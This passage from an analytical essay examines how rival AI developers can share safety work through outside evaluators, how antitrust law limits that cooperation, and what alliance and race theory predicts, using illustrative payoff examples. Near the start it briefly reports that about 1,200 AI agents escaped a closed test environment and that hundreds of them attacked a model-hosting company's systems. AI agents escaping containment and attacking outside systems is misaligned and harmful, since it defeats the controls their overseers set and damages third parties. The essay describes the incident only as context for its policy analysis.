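A developer can also share its work with an evaluator that doesn't compete with it. The evaluator may see much more than a rival would, because it has no product of its own to improve with what it learns. Rivals then learn only what the evaluator publishes or what its staff take with them to new jobs.

Developers have been under more pressure to allow this since July 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment that month, and how hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked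 together. In the 2025 exchange, by contrast, Anthropic's testers had no access to OpenAI's private reasoning text.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making this kind of access permanent. Under his plan, evaluators such as METR would work inside a developer and have access much like an employee's to its internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic committed to doing this. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow.

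It is unclear how far either company has carried out its promise. After the White House published an accord on AI safety on September 29, the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* still described embedded evaluators as something both companies had said they would introduce. The accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, calls for independent assessments of each company's safety practices, but it is voluntary. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other developers signed a declaration in Paris. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to permit some independent testing and to give early warnings of danger. This is far less testing than Amodei proposed. Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it.

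Employee-like access would show evaluators a developer's training runs in detail. The main risk is that an evaluator with such access to several developers could carry knowledge between them, as SEMATECH's suppliers could between chipmakers. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, already works with competing developers. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini cited Irregular's tests of how well the models could hack.

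Testers get better at the job by working with several developers, which benefits all the developers. But a tester who has learned at one company how to get the best performance out of a model will probably use that knowledge at the next. Evaluators could assign separate teams to separate clients, as Toyota kept its consultants apart from its buyers. That would be expensive in a field with few experts, and the teams would lose some of the benefit of comparing what they had seen. Evaluators' staff may also leave to work for a developer.

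Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a permanent body for some of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that it would resemble the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, and approve auditors. The founders have not settled whether it should test models itself.

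Such a body could reduce leaks by setting one standard for what auditors see and how they protect it. It could also give its founders power over their competitors. 李 reports a concern that the body might become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models openly and may have little say in its standards.

### Competition law

American antitrust law has limited some of this cooperation, or at least made companies more cautious about it. Just Security blames fear of the law for the lack of a coordinated response to adversarial distillation. Companies can ask the authorities for advice in advance, but the answer often takes months, and by then an attack may be over. Lawfare also argues that legal uncertainty discourages safety work between developers. The three companies' sharing through the Forum suggests that the law does not prevent all cooperation. They may be willing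 to exchange signs of an attack but hesitant to decide together how to respond. A company that would rather not share can also use the law as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from real caution.

The risk depends heavily on what the companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by the American authorities that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks without raising competition concerns. The authorities did not give the same assurance about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The Federal Trade Commission had made a similar distinction for GM and Toyota thirty years earlier.

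Agreements to slow down are much riskier legally. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation. The 1984 law on research consortia gives such agreements only partial protection. Amodei has said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver before companies could coordinate. OpenAI's Chris Lehane says the three companies can work together on safety without one. They may both be right, since cooperation on safety can mean anything from reporting a jailbreak to each other to agreeing when to release the next model.

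Officials have been reluctant to offer an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still being asked whether coordination on releasing new capabilities needs special protection.

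The White House accord may help because it says the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this provision could work as the waiver Amodei wanted and might be the most important part of the document. But a plaintiff has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. A voluntary accord may show which meetings the current administration will tolerate, but it doesn't change the law a court would apply.

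## Private and common benefits in joint AI safety work

AI developers have mostly limited their joint safety work to released models and public methods, which gives a partner little reason to race. They would face a harder choice if they studied unreleased models together or told each other how they train them. Alliance theory should help predict how they would behave, but nobody seems to have applied it to AI developers. The closest recent work, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), is mainly about antitrust law. Economists have modelled AI races, but they ask how fast and how carefully rivals develop AI, not what partners learn from each other. Any conclusions about learning races between AI developers are therefore inferences from other industries, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

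### Low relative scope

A joint safety project would cover a tiny part of a large developer's business. If it covered 2 percent, and what the developer learned were equally useful across the whole business, private benefits would be 49 times as large as common ones. The assumption of equal usefulness may be more accurate for an AI developer than for most firms, because its chatbot, programming tool and research assistant may all run on the same few models, so a better training method could improve all of them at once.

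The figure of 49 is misleading for two reasons, though. First, partners learn almost nothing they could sell from some safety work, such as isolating a model from the internet. Second, relative scope measures common benefits by how much business the partners do together, but a safety project has no product to sell. Its main common benefit may be preventing an accident in some other part of a partner's business.

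### When one developer's accident hurts the others

Suppose a serious accident at any developer would cost every developer 100, because customers would lose confidence and governments would impose new rules. If one partner learns a safety method that cuts its chance of causing such an accident from 10 to 2 percent, the other partner gains 8 on average. The other partner gains less if the public would blame only the developer responsible. If the accident would also bring the other partner new customers worth 40, it gains only 4.8 from the lower risk.

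Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when competing developers will take enough care. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a developer cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the chance it gives its rival of cooperating. Let $a$ be what it earns if both cooperate, $b$ if only it does, $c$ if only the rival does, and $d$ if neither does. It should cooperate if

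$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favor cooperation from this condition. The right-hand column below is an inference.

| Factor | Meaning | Closest idea in alliance research |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer expects its rival to cooperate | Relational capital |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both cooperate | Larger common benefits |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | A smaller loss from what the partner learns |
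| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival earns less | Smaller private benefits |
| Shared downside | Both earn less if neither cooperates | Accidents that hurt every developer |

Suppose $a$ is 10, $b$ is 2, $c$ is 9 and $d$ is 4. A developer should then take care only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If expected accidents also lower everyone's payoff by 1 for each careless developer, $b$ falls to 1, $c$ to 8 and $d$ to 2, and the threshold falls to one-third. Shared harm from accidents can therefore make careful development much easier to sustain.

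They do less to protect a safety alliance, because a partner can develop its own models carefully and still use what it learned to make them stronger. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research but recognize that ideas, data and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

### Why the common benefit may not keep a partner in

The stay-or-leave condition from the earlier battery example, $h(C - L) > k$, also applies to a developer that has already learned what it wanted from a joint safety project. Each further month uses researchers' time worth 1 ($k$) and brings a 25 percent chance that its partner masters the safety method ($h$). If the partner does, the developer gains 8 from the lower risk of accidents ($C$) but loses 6 ($L$), because the partner will also have picked up an insight that makes its own models more competitive.

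Staying another month has an expected gain of 0.25 × (8 − 6) = 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so the developer leaves. If the partner has a firewall that keeps the insight from its model builders and cuts the loss to 2, the expected gain is 0.25 × (8 − 2) = 1.5, and the developer stays.

This assumes that the partner can't finish without the developer. If the partner can finish alone and publishes the safety method, the developer gets its 8 whether it stays or leaves. The same is true of any reduction in risk from the partner's own models becoming safer. Leaving is then worth 8, while staying is worth 8 − 2 − 4, or 2, even with the firewall, since the partner takes four months on average. A perfect firewall would raise the value of staying only to 4.

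The developer should then stay only if the project would probably fail without it. With the firewall that cuts the loss to 2, it should stay only if the partner's chance of ever finishing alone is below one in four. A developer with rare expertise or the only suitable model might be in this position, but one of six companies working on a widely understood problem probably isn't.

Publishing capability-relevant insight can instead slow a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each bears only part of the risk that its speed adds. In the illustrative calibration, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would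 take 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same 69-month pace.

Gan calls this an ideal. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Still, the result suggests a problem for safety alliances. Publishing safety findings gives partners less reason to stay, while publishing capability-relevant insights removes the reward for leaving with them. Developers would usually rather publish the safety findings and keep the capability-relevant insights private, the combination that most favors leaving early.

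Partners could instead give members something useful every month. In the example without a firewall, a benefit worth more than 0.5 a month would be enough to keep the developer in. Warnings about new attacks, like those that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange, would suit this purpose because they are useful mainly while they are new. A single research project doesn't provide regular benefits unless the partners plan for them.

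### When one partner is ahead

The leading developer may have the most to lose from joint work. Bucknall and colleagues make the same argument about leading states. If the leader in the example would lose 12 when its partner finished, it should leave at once, because the safety benefit is only 8. A follower with few secrets might lose only 2, so it would stay.

But the leader may also have the most customers to lose after an accident. If this doubled its safety benefit to 16, staying would bring an expected gain of 0.25 × (16 − 12) = 1, equal to its cost. A follower that wants the leader's help could make staying more attractive by offering something in return.

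*The IAEA Solution* models a race in which a follower sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the rewards of leadership are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. In 2018, OpenAI made a promise that resembles the follower's side of this bargain. As Askell and colleagues recount, it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI did not ask for the leader's discoveries in return. A company could also argue for a long time about whether a rival was close enough or safe enough.

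The gap also matters for safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, but investing more reduces its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's investment in safety determines the risk of a disaster that hurts both states.

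In their model, enmity, between 0 and 1, is how much a state minds its rival winning safely. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance affects who wins. When decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins, and both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the gap is only 0.09, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.

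A joint project that passes capability-relevant insight from a leader to a follower could narrow the gap in this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model this because they treat capability as fixed. But if the same logic holds for companies, such a leak would be dangerous as well as bad for the leader.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a simplified race developed less safely. Helping a follower might therefore make it more careful and the leader less so. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states, a follower that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could add a second source of danger. Nobody knows which of these effects would be largest among AI companies.

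Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters too, as it would if any developer could cause an accident. They find that both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears the full cost of its own investment but shares the benefit with its rival, and so may rely on the rival to invest instead. In the simplest version of the model, where neither side knows its own capability, safety falls by up to 45 percent when enmity is 0.9 and both sides contribute equally to the risk.

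### Whether a rival can check a firewall

In the example, the loss is 2 if the firewall holds and 6 if it doesn't, so the developer should stay only if it thinks the firewall is more than 50 percent likely to hold. The developer can't easily find out whether the firewall is holding, because even an honest partner may not know whether a safety researcher's remark at lunch gave a colleague an idea about training.

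AI developers also have trouble building a firewall that leaves the safety work intact. Many safety methods change how a developer trains its models, so somebody on the training staff has to use them. If the firewall cuts the loss to 2 but also reduces the safety benefit from 8 to 5, the expected gain from staying is only 0.75 a month, and the developer leaves. To keep the developer from leaving, the firewall can reduce the safety benefit by at most 2.

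The slower a developer is to notice a breach, the more its partner gains from one. Suppose misusing an insight earns the partner 2 a month, and the developer will end cooperation worth 9 to the partner when it finds out. If the developer finds out after three months, the partner has gained 6, which is less than the 9 it loses. If the developer has to wait six months for the partner's next model to find out, the partner has gained 12 and comes out ahead by 3.

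*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar problem with agreements to slow down. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, slowing down is an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, much as in an assurance game.

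Restraint becomes harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Similarly, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped enter a war of attrition when they can't monitor each other well. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way first.

### What an outside evaluator could add

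An evaluator inside a developer could check a firewall better than a rival could. It could look at who opened the other partner's files and whether those people later changed the training code. If it could find a breach within weeks, the partner in the last example would gain little from committing one. But it would still struggle to tell a stolen idea from one an engineer would have had anyway.

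An evaluator could also run the joint tests, so that neither developer had to show the other its model. The results might still reveal who is ahead, and models of AI races differ on whether this helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency about internal capabilities helps. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it can help or hurt, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close put less effort into safety. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness was below 6, and more dangerous above that.

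The papers disagree largely because their models let rivals respond to information differently. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each rival chooses its safety level once, so a rival that learns the race is close only becomes more desperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so each can reward the other's restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible. This suggests that an evaluator should report whether each developer has kept an agreement, and be more careful about publishing exact rankings in a close race.

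### Researchers who know each other

Safety researchers at rival developers often know each other, and some have worked at the same company, so a joint project starts with some relational capital. A researcher who may want a job with the partner in two years has a good reason not to cheat its staff now, but also to impress them, perhaps by explaining more than she should.

A developer can't rely on its researchers staying. If a fifth of a project's researchers leave each year, only about half of the original team will remain after three years, and some of those who left may be working for developers that never agreed to any firewall.

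The survey of American companies gave only weak support to the idea that friendship itself protects secrets, and nobody has repeated it with AI developers. Relying on trust alone to protect the details of a training run would be risky. Trust seems more useful for making the joint work go well and settling small disputes before they reach executives. Askell and colleagues suggest that partners increase openness gradually, which limits what either can gain by cheating at any one step. Researchers who already know each other may be able to take the first steps sooner.

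### Knowledge that ages quickly and copies instantly

An insight about training AI models may lose most of its value in months, whereas Toyota's production methods stayed valuable for decades. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts Chinese laboratories only months behind American companies. If that is right, other developers will soon know much of what a leading developer knows today.

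This lets AI developers protect themselves by waiting, which Toyota couldn't do. Suppose the loss of 6 in the example comes from an advantage worth 1 a month for six months. If the developer starts the joint work four months later, the loss falls to 2, as it did with the firewall, and the developer doesn't have to trust anyone. But the safety benefit also comes later. If the 8 would have built up evenly over two years, the developer loses about 1.3 of it. Staying would still bring an expected gain of about 1.2 a month, so the developer would stay. Waiting is a much worse idea if the safety problem could cause an accident in the meantime.

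When safety methods become outdated quickly, partners also have a reason to stay in the alliance. A developer that has learned this year's methods may stay to learn next year's, unless it can read them in a published paper.

When the know-how is code or data that a partner can copy at once, there is hardly a learning race, because whoever gets the file has the skill. The outcome then depends on what the partners agree before anyone sends the file.

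Instant copying doesn't always make an alliance less stable. If the partner in the example were certain to finish within a month, staying would bring a gain of 8 − 6, or 2, for a cost of 1. The developer would stay even without a firewall, because it would no longer have to wait four months. But if the loss were greater than the benefit, instant copying would mean that the developer had no time to notice the partner misusing what it learned and end the cooperation.

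### Signs of a learning race

*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* most directly implies that a partner eager to learn but reluctant to share is a warning sign of a race. In joint safety work, a race might have several more specific signs, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| What a partner does | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about data, graders or failed runs that the project doesn't need | Its researchers don't yet know what matters | Whether it keeps asking after the limits are clear |
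| Sends model builders and soon calls them back | They are its best experts on the problem | What they work on next |
| Keeps asking questions but answers fewer | Its lawyers have become nervous | Whether the change follows a discovery |
| Withdraws people once it has mastered a method | The project is nearly finished | How much safety work remains |
| Hires the other partner's researchers | It is expanding its safety team | Which team they join |
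| Releases a model that is suddenly better at something the project touched | It found the method independently | Dated records from before the project |

A single sign of racing should not count for much. Suppose that 10 percent of partners race, and that a given sign appears in 60 percent of races and 20 percent of honest projects. A partner that shows the sign then has a 25 percent chance of racing. If it also shows a second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first, the chance rises to 50 percent. The signs probably aren't independent, though, since a cautious legal department could cause several at once.

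Outsiders would see only some of this, mainly the hiring and the new model. The partners would see most of the rest, but each has an interest in how the other's behavior looks. To make later disputes easier to settle, each partner could give an evaluator a sealed, dated description of its training methods before the work begins. If one then accused the other of taking an idea, the evaluator could open the accused partner's description and check whether it already had the idea.
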